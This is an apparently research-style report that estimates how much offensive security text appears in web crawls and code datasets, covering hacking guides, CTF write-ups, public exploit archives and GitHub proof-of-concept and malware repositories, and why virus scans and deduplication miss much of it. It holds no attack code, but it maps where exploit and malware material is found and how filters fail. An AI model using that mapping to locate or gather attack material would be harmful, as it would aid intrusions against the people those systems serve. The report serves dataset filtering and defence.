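Security frameworks describe attacks in general terms. ATT&CK, the best known, is MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Its page on phishing, for example, explains how attackers use deceptive messages and how defenders can detect them, but doesn't include a message ready to send. RedSage-Seed contains 1,655 ATT&CK pages, totalling 8.0 million tokens. Two related MITRE catalogues, CAPEC for attack patterns and CWE for types of programming weakness, add 2.0 million, and material from OWASP, a non-profit that works on web security, adds 0.5 million.

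Yu and colleagues got only 2.4 million tokens from 3,432 MITRE pages. They used a different converter, and their pages average 710 tokens, compared with 4,806 for ATT&CK pages in RedSage-Seed. ATT&CK is a small source by either count, though its exact size is unclear.

Hacking guides are more practical. The HackTricks wiki, organised by technique, has 1,050 pages and 3.1 million tokens. Null Byte's 1,002 tutorials have 4.4 million tokens. Hacking Articles, a blog by Raj Chandel, is the largest of the four offensive sources. Its 1,384 posts average 13,920 tokens and total 19.3 million, just over half of the offensive material in RedSage-Seed.

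Suryanto and colleagues don't list the size of one of their sources, PayloadsAllTheThings, a popular GitHub collection of inputs for testing web applications. If it were as large as HackTricks, it would add about 3 million tokens.

Ordinary security blogs are a bigger gap. Bayer and colleagues collected 151,000 posts from just 38 blogs, totaling 169 million tokens, more than four times the offensive part of RedSage-Seed. The posts include threat warnings and basic explanations as well as information about exploits, and nobody has sorted them. If one token in ten belonged to a post that taught an attack, these blogs would add 17 million tokens. The total for the named guides is best treated as a minimum.

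### Competition write-ups

The fourth offensive source in RedSage-Seed is 0xdf's blog. Its 596 write-ups contain 11.0 million tokens. The average write-up has 18,472 tokens, equivalent to nearly 14,000 words.

Competitors write for other players. They publish solutions to show that they solved a challenge and to share what they learned, according to *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021). Readers who want to learn need to see how the challenge was solved, so write-ups often record the tools and dead ends as well as the steps that produced the flag, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes. A player might list the services running on a practice machine, try two that lead nowhere, and then find a password in a forgotten backup file. Each stage adds commands and pasted output to the write-up. A CVE record, by contrast, only has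 to identify the flaw clearly enough for people to patch it.

Most public write-ups are probably much shorter than 0xdf's. The main index is CTFtime, a website that lists competitions and lets players post or link to their solutions. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports collecting 8,361 write-ups from it. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber-Zero* that many entries were little more than links to other websites. They removed entries shorter than 1,000 characters, those without a flag they could verify, and those from competitions they wanted to use for testing, which left 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions.

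Neither team gives an average length, so the token total is an estimate. At 0xdf's average length, the 6,188 write-ups would contain 114 million tokens. At the average for Null Byte tutorials, 4,402 tokens, they would contain 27 million. If every write-up were close to the 1,000-character minimum, about 250 tokens, the total would be 1.5 million. The 27 million estimate seems the most reasonable, but the real total could easily be a third of that or three times as much.

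CTFtime also misses many write-ups. *CTF-Dojo* matched the write-ups it collected from CTFtime to only 150 of 658 challenges, although inconsistent names may explain some of the failures. Volunteers who maintain dc865's *CTF write-ups*, a GitHub archive, complain that solutions are scattered around the web and often disappear when a blog shuts down. A crawl archive that goes back to 2007 may therefore contain write-ups that no current index lists.

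Even a few thousand write-ups contain enough information about hacking methods to improve a model. Zhuo and colleagues had one language model play a competitor and another play the computer under attack, and gave the write-up only to the second. They then trained other models on 9,464 of the resulting sessions. One of these, Qwen3-32B, solved 33.4% of the challenges in three test sets, up from 22.0% before this training. Because the training used simulated sessions, in which the competitor got hints when stuck, the result doesn't show what a model would learn from reading the same write-ups in a web crawl.

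### Counting documents or counting tokens

The table puts the sources together, with one copy of each.

| Source | Documents | Average tokens | Total tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | 419,000 | 310 | 130 million | Estimate |
| ATT&CK, CAPEC, CWE and OWASP | 3,715 | 2,833 | 10.5 million | Counted |
| HackTricks | 1,050 | 2,924 | 3.1 million | Counted |
| Null Byte | 1,002 | 4,402 | 4.4 million | Counted |
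| Hacking Articles | 1,384 | 13,920 | 19.3 million | Counted |
| 0xdf's write-ups | 596 | 18,472 | 11.0 million | Counted |
| CTFtime write-ups | 6,188 | 4,402 | 27 million | Estimate; length assumed |

There are 41 times as many vulnerability records as guides and write-ups, but the records contain only twice as many tokens in total. If only the records' descriptions are counted, at 71 tokens each, the guides and write-ups contain twice as many tokens as the records. One of 0xdf's write-ups is as long as 60 NVD records.

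So although 97% of the documents in this table are vulnerability records, that figure gives a poor idea of what a model reads. A researcher who drew 1,000 of these documents at random would likewise expect about one of 0xdf's write-ups, although those write-ups make up 5% of the text. Drawing documents in proportion to their length would avoid this.

The total for the whole table ranges from 80 to 290 million tokens when the main assumptions are set to their extremes. The low estimate counts only the description of each CVE and assumes the shortest possible CTFtime write-ups, while the high estimate assumes every CTFtime write-up is as long as 0xdf's.

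### Mirrors, translations and scraped copies

A crawl can contain far more text than the original sources because other websites republish them. Vulnerability records are especially easy to copy. SingCERT, Singapore's national response team, compiles a weekly list from the NVD, for example *Security Bulletin 02 September 2026* (2026). The University of New Mexico hosts a searchable copy of the vulnerability catalogue through OpenCVE. This copy includes withdrawn entries whose only text is an instruction not to use the number.

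FineWeb's deduplication would miss many of these copies. Suppose two websites show the same 71-token description, each on a page of 310 tokens, and the pages have no other text in common. They share 71 of 549 distinct tokens, or 13%. FineWeb's MinHash settings would match such a pair about one time in a million. Exact mirrors with the same layout would match, but only if they were in the same crawl.

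The effect could be large. At the end of 2024 the catalogue had about 262,000 entries, or 81 million tokens. If ten websites each carried all of them, and FineWeb held six copies of every page (the average that Yu and colleagues found for security text), the records would take up nearly 5 billion tokens, about a third of the Trend Micro count. This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the mirrors. After deduplication, however, the Trend Micro documents average 759 tokens, so even if every document included a full 310-token record, records would make up no more than 41% of the text.

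Language models now also produce reworded copies of vulnerability records. cve.now's *A free CVE feed for agents* merges several vulnerability databases and adds model-written summaries. A reworded summary shares few five-word sequences with the original, so MinHash would treat it as new text.

Guides and write-ups are also duplicated. A volunteer group called CTFs maintains GitHub archives of write-ups from 2014 to 2017, which other users have copied, or forked, about 2,300 times. The Stack v2 would discard most of these copies as near-duplicates. FineWeb's language filter rejects translations, so a guide in ten languages would count once there. A multilingual corpus could hold all ten versions, and comparing sequences of words would not reveal that they were the same guide.

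If FineWeb contained six copies of every page from the four offensive sources in RedSage-Seed, those copies would total about 227 million tokens. That would be 1.5% of the Trend Micro count of cybersecurity text, or 0.25% of the RedSage count.

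## How many public exploits are there, where are they, and how many work?

Exploit archives and similar websites hold about 200,000 public exploits and proofs of concept, and GitHub has another 20,000 or so repositories of them. Many are copies, some contain no attack code, and a few infect the computer of anyone who runs them. When security researchers tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from public instructions alone, they succeeded with 28%. The material totals about 290 million tokens, or 0.002% of FineWeb, though that estimate depends heavily on assumptions about length.

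### The largest count

Dang and colleagues made the largest count. They searched two decades of research papers for the databases that security researchers use, added the sources that the NVD links to most often for exploits, and collected what they could from 13 platforms. This gave them 470,921 reports.

| Platform | Type | Reports | Share that give steps to trigger the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
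| Red Hat Bugzilla | Bug tracker | 176,105 | 76% |
| PHP bug tracker | Bug tracker | 80,477 | 42% |
| Packet Storm | Exploit archive | 52,109 | 54% |
| Exploit-DB | Exploit archive | 45,784 | 32% |
| Seebug | Exploit archive | 44,232 | 44% |
| CXSecurity | Exploit archive | 40,385 | 53% |
| Chromium | Bug tracker | 10,217 | 84% |
| Openwall | Mailing-list archive | 6,972 | 56% |
| GitHub | Code host | 5,444 | Not measured |
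| Hunter | Bug-bounty site | 3,812 | 53% |
| Metasploit | Attack tool | 2,101 | 0% |
| Talos | Company research team | 1,769 | 76% |
| Vulnerability Lab | Research group | 1,516 | 98% |

The two biggest sources, which together account for 54% of the reports, are ordinary bug trackers, where people report faults of every kind. For example, someone might report that a calendar function crashes when a program asks it for 30 February. The report would include code that triggers the crash, so it would look like a PoC, but nobody could use it to break into anything. Most of the 256,582 reports from these two trackers are probably crash reports of this sort.

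Without them and the Chromium browser's tracker, the total falls to about 204,000. Packet Storm, Exploit-DB, Seebug and CXSecurity hold 89% of that. The smaller total is closer to what most people would mean by public exploits, although it still includes many scripts that only crash a program.

Across the 13 platforms, 68% of these reports use a program to trigger the flaw, most often one written in Python. The others give the reader something to paste into a web page or list steps to take by hand. A filter that looked only for program code could therefore miss nearly a third of the reports.

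### A few big sources and thousands of small ones

The NVD labels some of the links in its vulnerability records "Exploit" to show that the linked page describes an attack. Dang and colleagues traced these links to 3,329 domains. The top 19 sources, each with more than 500 links, account for 75% of them. The rest are spread across more than 3,000 domains, many of them presumably personal blogs and company websites.

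A developer could therefore deal with most of the linked material by writing rules for a short list of sites. Material on other sites would be much harder to deal with, because exploits may be a small part of what each one publishes. The short list also includes GitHub, which no developer of a coding model would want to block outright.

Links are only a rough guide to where the text is. They cover only flaws with a CVE number, and only when somebody has added the link. Some are also dead, including more than 11,000 to SecurityFocus, a vulnerability site that has closed. A web archive may have copied its pages while they were up.

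### The move to GitHub

Akhoundali and colleagues studied the links in CVE records and found that Exploit-DB was the main place to publish exploits between 2006 and 2010, and that GitHub has led since 2018. Of the 59,504 exploit links for CVEs issued from 2018 to 2025, 28,330 (48%) point to GitHub. The researchers suggest that exploit writers choose GitHub because they can publish code there without review and because the code appears on their public profiles.

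Exploit-DB is still large but now grows slowly. It had 46,991 entries in February 2026, only about 1,200 more than Dang and colleagues had found some 19 months earlier. Metasploit had 2,628 exploits covering at least 971 CVEs. These are ready-made modules, so they need less adapting than a stranger's script. Nuclei had 12,644 templates covering 3,867 CVEs, though many of the templates only check whether a flaw is present.

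To find exploits on GitHub, Akhoundali and colleagues searched for "CVE-" followed by each year since 1999. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split larger searches by repository creation date. They excluded forks, looked for CVE numbers in each repository's title, description, tags and README file, and kept repositories that named one to ten CVEs.

The search found 19,572 repositories, 97% of which named a single CVE. Together they covered 8,453 CVEs, or 2.5% of the catalogue. The repository count understates how much exploit material GitHub holds, because the limit of ten excludes large collections of exploits and the search misses attacks that people describe in GitHub's discussion pages.

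A few well-known flaws account for a large share of the proof-of-concept repositories on GitHub. In *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, Robin The (2026) studied repositories for 5,775 CVEs, excluding forks, and found that the 20 most popular CVEs account for up to 15% of them. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java component, has 408 repositories.

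Exploit authors also prefer serious flaws. Akhoundali and colleagues found GitHub repositories for 7.5% of recent CVEs with severity scores of 9 or more, but for only 1.4% of those scoring below 4.

Whether a vulnerability has a public PoC also depends on the type of flaw. Among the 25 most important types of software weakness, Dang and colleagues found the most PoCs for code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run text as code. About 44% of those CVEs had a public PoC, compared with 10% for out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it shouldn't. Injection attacks are often easy to write and follow familiar patterns, while an out-of-bounds read may only leak a little data and be useful as one step in a longer attack. Public exploits therefore give a model far more training examples of some techniques than of others.

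### Why one study finds 2.5% and another 21%

Dang and colleagues found a public PoC for 49,667 of 234,982 CVEs (21.1%). This is more than eight times the share Akhoundali and colleagues found on GitHub, but the two figures are compatible.

GitHub's coverage is low mainly because most exploits for older flaws are elsewhere. GitHub opened in 2008, when the CVE catalogue was already nine years old, and became the leading source of exploits only a decade later. Its coverage is somewhat better for recent flaws, at 3.1% of CVEs since 2018 that have a severity score. The three platforms with the most CVE-numbered reports, apparently Exploit-DB, CXSecurity and Seebug, together cover 33,218 CVEs, or 14% of the catalogue as it stood in 2024.

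Dang and colleagues also defined a PoC more loosely. They counted a bug-tracker report that names a CVE, while Akhoundali and colleagues counted only whole repositories.

The third difference is the date. The catalogue grew by about 40% between the two studies, so the same 49,667 CVEs would have been only about 15% of it in February 2026. Dang and colleagues had collected only 5,444 reports from GitHub, so many of the repositories in the later study would be new to their collection. If none of the 8,453 CVEs on GitHub had been among their 49,667, the combined share would be about 18%. The figure for early 2026 is probably between 15% and 18%, or slightly higher if other platforms had since added many PoCs.

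### What a search by CVE number misses

Most studies of GitHub depend on CVE numbers to find exploits, but only 87,251 (18.5%) of the 470,921 reports that Dang and colleagues collected have one.

The bug trackers explain part of this, since an ordinary crash doesn't get a CVE number. But even if none of the 87,251 numbered reports came from Bugzilla or the PHP tracker, they would make up only 41% of the 214,000 reports on the other 11 platforms. A search by CVE number would therefore miss at least 59% of the reports on those platforms.

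The gaps have several causes. Some authors publish an exploit before the flaw has a CVE number and never go back to add it. One PoC, for example, appeared on CXSecurity in February 2022, three months before its CVE record. Other authors leave the field blank or fill it in incorrectly. Some flaws never get a CVE record because the vendor doesn't confirm them or prefers to keep its own list.

Nobody knows how many exploit repositories on GitHub don't mention a CVE number. These studies miss any that don't, such as a repository named only after the product it attacks. If GitHub authors gave CVE numbers 41% of the time, there would be about 48,000 exploit repositories, not 19,572. The real share could be higher than 41%, because a CVE number in the title helps people find a repository.

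### How many are copies

Most of the exploit repositories on GitHub are forks. Robin The searched for CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024 and found 87,832 repositories, of which 74,688 (85%) were forks and 13,144 were originals. Log4Shell alone had 4,261 forks.

To find exact copies, the study compressed the latest version of each repository into a file and computed its hash, a short code that stays the same only if the contents do. This left 19,988 distinct repositories, 6,844 more than the number of originals, so at least that many distinct versions exist only as forks. Some forks contain real changes. Others are probably snapshots of a repository that its owner later edited, perhaps only to fix a typo in the README, so the number of independently written exploits is probably closer to 13,000 than 20,000.

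PoCs repeated across archives are less often exact copies. Of the 49,667 CVEs with a PoC in the collection by Dang and colleagues, 52% had only one, 45% had between two and five, and 307 CVEs had more than ten. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, had about 40. Several PoCs for one flaw aren't necessarily copies, since there may be more than one way to attack it. When Dang and colleagues compared the wording, they found duplicate submissions for 15.8% of the CVEs that had several text PoCs.

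So deduplication would remove most of the forks on GitHub but much less of the text in archives.

### How many work

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the same study. Dang and colleagues chose 150 CVEs at random from those with PoC reports, and collected 327 reports about them. They split participants with more than three years' security experience into two groups, and each group tried to reproduce all 150 flaws. When the groups got different results, they discussed the case and tried again.

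Using only the reports, they reproduced 42 of the 150 CVEs, or 28%. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 21% to 35%. The success rate for individual reports may be much lower, because 63 of the CVEs had more than one report and a single good one was enough. If only one report worked for each of the 42, the success rate per report would be 13%.

Reports with code were easier to reproduce. Participants reproduced 34 of the 83 flaws (41%) that they could trigger with a program. (The paper gives 51%, which doesn't match its own counts.) They reproduced only 8 of 67 (12%) when they had to carry out the steps by hand. People who write such reports often assume that readers already know the software, and leave out details a newcomer would need.

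The participants then tried to repair the failures, which brought the total to 118, or 78.7%. Combining several reports on the same flaw rescued 27 CVEs. Language models rescued another 49:

- In 37 cases a model worked out missing details, such as which operating system to use.
- In nine it diagnosed an error message.
- In three it rewrote an old exploit to run on a modern system.

Without help from a model, combining reports would therefore have raised the success rate only to 46%. The participants used a version of GPT-4o, and newer models would probably repair more.

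Nobody could reproduce 32 of the flaws. In 22 of those cases, the participants couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because it was no longer available. The instructions in those reports might have worked when they were written.

Exploits that don't work still matter for filtering because a language model can learn from an exploit without running it. A script for software that no longer exists can still show a technique that works on something else. A developer who removed only working exploits would have to test every exploit to find them, and would still leave much of the useful material in the corpus.

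### Missing details

Dang and colleagues also checked how complete the reports were. They searched for fixed text patterns to find some items, such as the trigger steps, and trained a small language model to find others, such as the author and software version. The average report lacked about 30% of the items.

Individual details vary widely around that average. More than 90% of reports have a title, an author and a date, none of which helps much with an attack. Only 58% give the steps for triggering the flaw, and fewer than 1% explain how to tell whether the attempt succeeded. Combining reports from Exploit-DB, CXSecurity and Seebug raised the share with trigger steps from 43% to 67%.

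Completeness is also a poor measure of whether an exploit is usable. By this test, no Metasploit module has trigger steps, and almost none gives a software version in the form the researchers looked for. Yet these modules are among the easiest exploits to run, because the Metasploit framework handles those details. But a long bug report can pass the test without describing anything an attacker would want.

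### Repositories without an exploit

Some GitHub repositories that name a CVE contain no attack. Akhoundali and colleagues were measuring how much attention each flaw receives, so when they reviewed 200 repositories by hand, they accepted scanners, patches and even repositories with no working code as valid. Their 1% noise rate shows that nearly all the repositories are about the CVEs they name, but not that 99% contain exploits.

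Robin The looked specifically for attack code in 150 repositories and found none in 20 of them. Those 20 contained things like fixes, practice applications with deliberate flaws, and honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks). The sample had 15 repositories for each of ten programming languages, so Python and C# had equal weight, although Python has 40 times as many original repositories. Because all 15 Python repositories had an exploit, the share without one among all repositories in these ten languages is probably below 13%.

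But GitHub hadn't identified any programming language in 3,894 of the 13,144 originals, or 30%. Some repositories consist only of a README that describes the attack. If most of these 3,894 are like that, about a third of original repositories have no exploit code. A description can still count as offensive material if it is detailed enough.

### Exploits written by language models

Language models have made it easy to publish something that looks like an exploit. In December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Jacob Baines's *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* describes how the security company VulnCheck reviewed the exploits published afterward. VulnCheck's staff check public exploits by hand before adding them to a database.

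Baines describes the first wave as "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits". The next day, someone published a working PoC, and other developers began to adapt it. By noon on 10 December, a week after the disclosure, VulnCheck had approved 128 GitHub exploits and rejected 127. The rejected exploits include broken, misleading and fake code, and Baines doesn't say how much of it was AI-generated.

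Even attackers had trouble telling working exploits from broken ones. Amazon's cloud division saw many of them trying public React2Shell PoCs that don't work in real conditions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

Popularity helps a person pick out the better exploits, but it would be a crude filter. Of the 128 exploits that VulnCheck approved, 72 had no stars on GitHub and another 21 had just one, so a filter that required at least two stars would have missed nearly three quarters of them.

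React2Shell is a single, unusual case. Baines writes that VulnCheck had never had to review so many exploits for one flaw. An obscure flaw attracts fewer people who want to be first, so a smaller share of the exploits for it may be junk. Language models have also improved a great deal since December 2025, and more of the exploits they write probably work now. If so, future crawls will contain more machine-written exploits, and a smaller share of them will be harmless failures.

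### Fake exploits that carry malware

A small share of PoC repositories attack the person who downloads them. The usual victims are penetration testers and other security professionals.

*Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) checked 47,285 repositories for three warning signs: connections to suspicious internet addresses, hidden commands, and ready-made Windows programs that antivirus tools recognise as malware. Of these repositories, 899 (1.9%) had at least one sign. An earlier version of the paper reported 4,893 (10.3%), and news coverage such as Bitdefender's repeated that figure, which has since been replaced.

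These traps are hard to find because a genuine exploit also looks like malware. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) describes a detection tool that the same team built and tested on 20,423 distinct repositories. The tool found programs or web addresses worth checking in 4,839 of them. In a sample of 312 such repositories, the scanning service VirusTotal flagged 101, but an experienced analyst confirmed only 33 of those as malicious. The other two thirds were false alarms, typically because the scanner had detected an ordinary hacking tool.

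Applying the confirmed share, about 10.5%, to all 4,839 gives an estimate of 508 malicious repositories, or 2.5% of the total. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 1.7% to 3.3%. The paper calls its estimate a lower bound because it leaves out repositories whose only warning sign was an IP address or encoded text. A check of 100 repositories in which the tool had found nothing turned up no malicious ones, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%, which would add some 400 more.

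These repositories tend to stay online. By March 2025, GitHub had removed only seven of the 92,602 repositories in the full collection, which includes copies, and owners had taken down another 7,843. GitHub permits exploits published for research, so it has no reason to remove genuine ones, and it doesn't check each repository for traps.

In July 2026, at least seven fake exploit repositories were spreading ChocoPoC, a program that steals data from the victim's computer, according to ThreatCluster's *ChocoPoC Malware Targets Cybersecurity Researchers via Trojanized GitHub Exploits* (2026). The attackers put the harmful code in separate Python packages that the exploits used, so a corpus that copied only the repositories might contain the fake exploits but not the malware.

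At 2.5%, fake exploits hardly affect the total amount of text. They mainly affect its quality, because a model may learn from code that is presented as an exploit for one flaw but does something else.

### How much text this is

None of these studies measured its collection in tokens, so the total has to rest on assumed lengths. For GitHub, El Yadmani and colleagues report a median of 414 lines of readable text per repository, or about 4,100 tokens at ten tokens per line. This may be too high for a typical repository, since the median appears to cover only repositories in which the tool found something to check, which is more likely in longer ones.

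The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per archive entry, enough for a short description and a script. The assumed lengths for Metasploit modules and Nuclei templates are based on a module being a small program and a template usually being a page or less.

| Source | Items | Assumed tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit archives and research sites | 197,786 | 1,000 | 198 million |
| GitHub repositories, without forks | 19,572 | 4,140 | 81 million |
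| Nuclei templates | 12,644 | 500 | 6 million |
| Metasploit exploits | 2,628 | 2,000 | 5 million |
| Total | | | 290 million |

Halving every assumed length would lower the total to 145 million tokens, and doubling every one would raise it to 580 million. The total excludes the three bug trackers, which would add about 133 million tokens at 500 per report, but most of that text wouldn't help an attacker. It also excludes the thousands of smaller websites. If they hold a third as much as the big sources, as their share of exploit links suggests, adding them alone would bring the total to nearly 390 million.

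The GitHub estimate uses the median because the average would be misleading. A quarter of the repositories have more than 2,290 lines, and the largest has 28.8 million. Very large repositories probably include entire applications or data files, and the exploit is only a small part, so counting every line could multiply the GitHub total without adding much offensive material.

Even the central estimate is more than four times the 65 million tokens in the best-known hacking guides and competition write-ups, but it is tiny compared with a web crawl. If FineWeb held six copies of every archive page, the average that Yu and colleagues found for security text, those copies would total about 1.2 billion tokens, or 8% of the Trend Micro count of cybersecurity text and 1.3% of the RedSage count. The real amount is probably smaller, because FineWeb drops any page that contains a curly bracket, and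 many exploits contain one.

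## How much malware and exploit code is in code datasets?

The only published count for a large code dataset comes from a virus scan. When Lozhkov and colleagues prepared the data for StarCoder2, they scanned 654 million files and removed 59,442 (0.009%). Many of those were probably infected web pages and scripts, and the scan almost certainly missed most malware source code and exploits. Counts of GitHub repositories suggest that malware and exploits make up about 0.02% to 0.1% of the repositories in a dataset like The Stack, but nobody has measured the share directly.

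### How the scan worked

ClamAV, a free antivirus program, compares each file with a list of signatures. A signature can be a hash, which matches only one exact file, or a sequence of characters that appears in a known piece of malware. If a virus always displayed the message "Gerald was here", for example, that sentence could be the signature. ClamAV would then detect every copy of the virus in which the message had not been changed.

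Lozhkov and colleagues added third-party signatures from SaneSecurity, leaving out those with a high risk of false alarms. They scanned source code, notebooks, discussion threads and proposed code changes. They didn't scan documentation, Stack Overflow, research papers, Wikipedia or the mathematics datasets, which together hold about 68 billion of the 913 billion tokens in their largest training mixture. Stack Overflow and research papers include some text about attacks.

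A clean scan result can also be misleading. In the Hugging Face forum post *One parquet file of my dataset was marked unsafe*, a user reports that ClamAV flagged a dataset file as a Trojan. The user then ran ClamAV at home with 8.7 million signatures and got an "OK". But that scan's summary shows 0.00 MB scanned out of 470 MB read, so ClamAV probably skipped the file because it was too large. The Stack v2 leaves out very large files, so this problem probably didn't affect its scan much.

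### What the scan flagged

Ten signatures account for 40% of the flagged files. Their names give a rough idea of what they detect.

| Type of signature | Files flagged | Share of all flagged files |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful VBScript (one signature) | 11,876 | 20% |
| Suspicious JavaScript (five) | 6,681 | 11% |
| Spam (two) | 2,389 | 4% |
| JavaScript exploits on hacked websites (one) | 2,251 | 4% |
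| Other malware (one) | 814 | 1% |
| All signatures outside the top ten | 35,431 | 60% |

Some viruses add a program in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, to every web page they find on a computer. A developer who doesn't notice may upload the infected pages to GitHub, which would help explain why 11,336 of the flagged files are HTML pages. Another 13,281 are plain text. Spam signatures are meant to detect junk email, so the files they flagged may have nothing to do with hacking.

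### Why it missed most attack code

Antivirus programs look for malware in the form that reaches victims. A programmer who writes a virus in C compiles it into machine code, and a signature taken from the machine code won't match the original C. JavaScript and VBScript malware reaches victims as source code, which is probably why these languages appear so often in the results.

Most malware source code on GitHub is in other languages. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-reviewed collection of 6,032 Windows malware programs from GitHub, of which 1,765 are in Python, 1,568 in C++ and 691 in C. None of these three languages is among the ten with the most flagged files in The Stack v2. The tenth, JSON, had 547, so the scan flagged at most 547 Python files. If The Stack v2 contained a third of the Python programs in *MASCOT*, with one file each, it would have 588 malicious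 Python files from that collection alone, more than the scan could have flagged.

Antivirus software doesn't always detect malware from code datasets, even after the code is compiled. *MASCOT* submitted 1,161 compiled C and C++ programs to VirusTotal, which runs more than 70 antivirus engines, and no engine flagged 9.9% of them. Some of these may have been harmless programs whose READMEs exaggerated what they could do, since *MASCOT* relied on each README to decide whether a program was malicious.

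Exploits and attack tools are even less likely to match. A proof of concept that crashes a music player doesn't infect anything, so antivirus companies have little reason to write a signature for it. New malware has no signature until somebody finds and analyses it. Rules written for scripts can be unreliable too. *AutoMalDesc* (2025) collected 157,126 scripts from VirusTotal and labelled them with detection rules, but the labels were too noisy to use for training.

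The 0.009% is therefore best read as the share of files that matched known malware, and not as a measure of offensive code.

### Malware repositories on GitHub

*SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) made the first large count of malware source code. It searched GitHub for 137 keywords, including types of malware and the names of well-known viruses. It ran each search in seven sort orders to get around GitHub's limit of 1,000 results, and found 97,375 repositories. A classifier then classified 7,504 of them as malware, based on text such as the title, description and README. On labelled examples, the classifier had 89% precision and 86% recall. GitHub had about 32 million public repositories at the time, so the 7,504 were about 0.023% of the total.

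The true number may have been much higher. Three computer scientists reviewed a random sample of 1,000 of the 97,375 repositories and agreed that 313 were malware, which suggests about 30,000 in total, or 31%. The classifier's precision and recall imply only about 7,800, or 8%. The gap was smaller for repositories found with the single keyword "malware", where the classifier labeled 25% as malware and the reviewers at least 31%. One explanation is that the classifier missed malware whose authors describe it in less obvious terms.

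It's also unclear how fast the number was growing. The paper's abstract gives tenfold growth every four years, but its list of findings says that new malware repositories "more than" triple in that time. *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse* (Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil, 2024), a later study that used the data, cites a doubling every three years, or about 2.5-fold growth every four.

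More recent collections are smaller because people checked every item. *MASCOT* took a year to build and covers programs up to February 2025. Most of the same team then spent five to six months on a collection of Android malware. *MASCOT-Android* (Li, S and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,093 programs, more than a quarter of them found through forks of other malware. Both collections leave out forks with only trivial changes, such as a new author's name. Together they contain 7,125 programs, but there are probably many more that the searches missed.

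The Android study also tried an automated search, which gives a better idea of the current volume. It found 11,982 suspicious repositories last updated between 2 and 8 March 2025. Removing duplicates and repositories without a README left 595, which a classifier labelled as malware for Android (83) or Windows (512). The researchers checked the 83 and found that nine were harmless. If the same error rate applied to the Windows group, the week's total would be about 530 malware repositories.

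Each repository has only one date of last update, so weekly counts can be added without double counting. At 530 a week, the total would be about 27,600 malware repositories a year. This estimate is rough because the week may not have been typical and the search also followed links to other repositories by the same authors.

Nobody yet knows how much of this code was written by language models. *MASCOT-Android* ran two AI-text detectors on its collection, but they flagged some programs from before 2018, when no language model could have written them. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which has a dataset of 392 labelled cases, reports that abuse of GitHub has received little systematic study.

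### Malware from other sources

Criminals also publish malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the sites where programmers download ready-made JavaScript and Python code. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) combined three public collections of malicious PyPI packages and found descriptions for 7,377 of them. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) used a research database of 3,258 malicious npm packages, about a fifth of which were corrupt or empty, or had no sensitive operations to analyse. A crawl of GitHub would include these packages only if somebody had also uploaded them there.

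Researchers can produce far more malware code by reconstructing it from compiled programs, a process called decompilation. *SBAN* (2025), a dataset for training code models, contains 676,151 malware samples, nearly 95 times as many as the two hand-reviewed GitHub collections. Decompiled code is harder to read than the original because it usually lacks the programmer's comments and variable names. Even so, one upload of this kind could add more malware to a code dataset than years of ordinary activity on GitHub.

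### How malware and ordinary code overlap

Much of the code in a malware repository isn't malicious. A program that steals passwords still has to open files, connect to the internet and draw buttons, and its author often copies the code for these tasks from elsewhere.

Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues studied how malicious code spreads between GitHub, Stack Overflow and underground hacking forums. They gathered more than 12 million functions, the small blocks from which programs are built. They discarded any function identical to one in a set of ordinary projects, then scored the rest by how many function calls and software libraries each shared with known malware.

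Of the repositories the method kept from a test set of 100 malware repositories and 100 ordinary ones, 93.1% were malicious. If only 0.1% of repositories were malware, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%. The method worked much better on whole repositories (F1 of 0.76) than on single functions (0.54), so a filter that judges each file separately, as ClamAV does, misses useful information.

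The README may be the most useful file for identifying malware, since it usually explains what the program is for. In *MASCOT-Android*, a simple classifier using only READMEs distinguished malware from ordinary software with 96.3% accuracy. A similar classifier using only Java code reached 89.8% on a different set of 1,212 programs, and removing the comments and replacing all the names in the code made almost no difference. One of the strongest signs of malware in the code was the term "SMS", which is also common in legitimate messaging apps.

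Some software has both honest and criminal uses. One example in *MASCOT-Android* is an app that answers certain text messages with the phone's location. The researchers class it as malware because it can track a victim, but an owner could also use it to find a lost phone. *MASCOT* includes a version of chntpw, a well-known tool for resetting forgotten Windows passwords. Counts of malware therefore depend on how reviewers classify such software, even when people check every program.

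Malware authors also copy from each other over long periods. *MASCOT* traces parts of XOR-USB, a program from 2009, to later malware from 2010, 2016 and 2021. Some of the copied functions still have their original names, yet VirusTotal's engines missed some of the programs that contain them. Removing duplicate files from a dataset wouldn't remove these functions, because each one is a small part of a different file. Blocking XOR-USB's repository wouldn't remove the later copies either.

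### A rough estimate of the share

Adding up the known repositories gives a low estimate. *SourceFinder* found 7,504 repositories with malware, the two hand-reviewed collections contain 7,125, and the search by CVE number described earlier found 19,572 with exploits. The total is 34,201, or fewer if the malware collections overlap.

*The Stack v2 Dataset Overview*, an AI-written summary, puts that dataset at 104.2 million repositories. If all 34,201 repositories were in it, they would make up 0.03%. That slightly overstates the share of known cases, because many of the repositories date from after September 2023, when The Stack v2 ends. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026) gives 173 million repositories for the training set of the successor dataset, which would make the share 0.02%.

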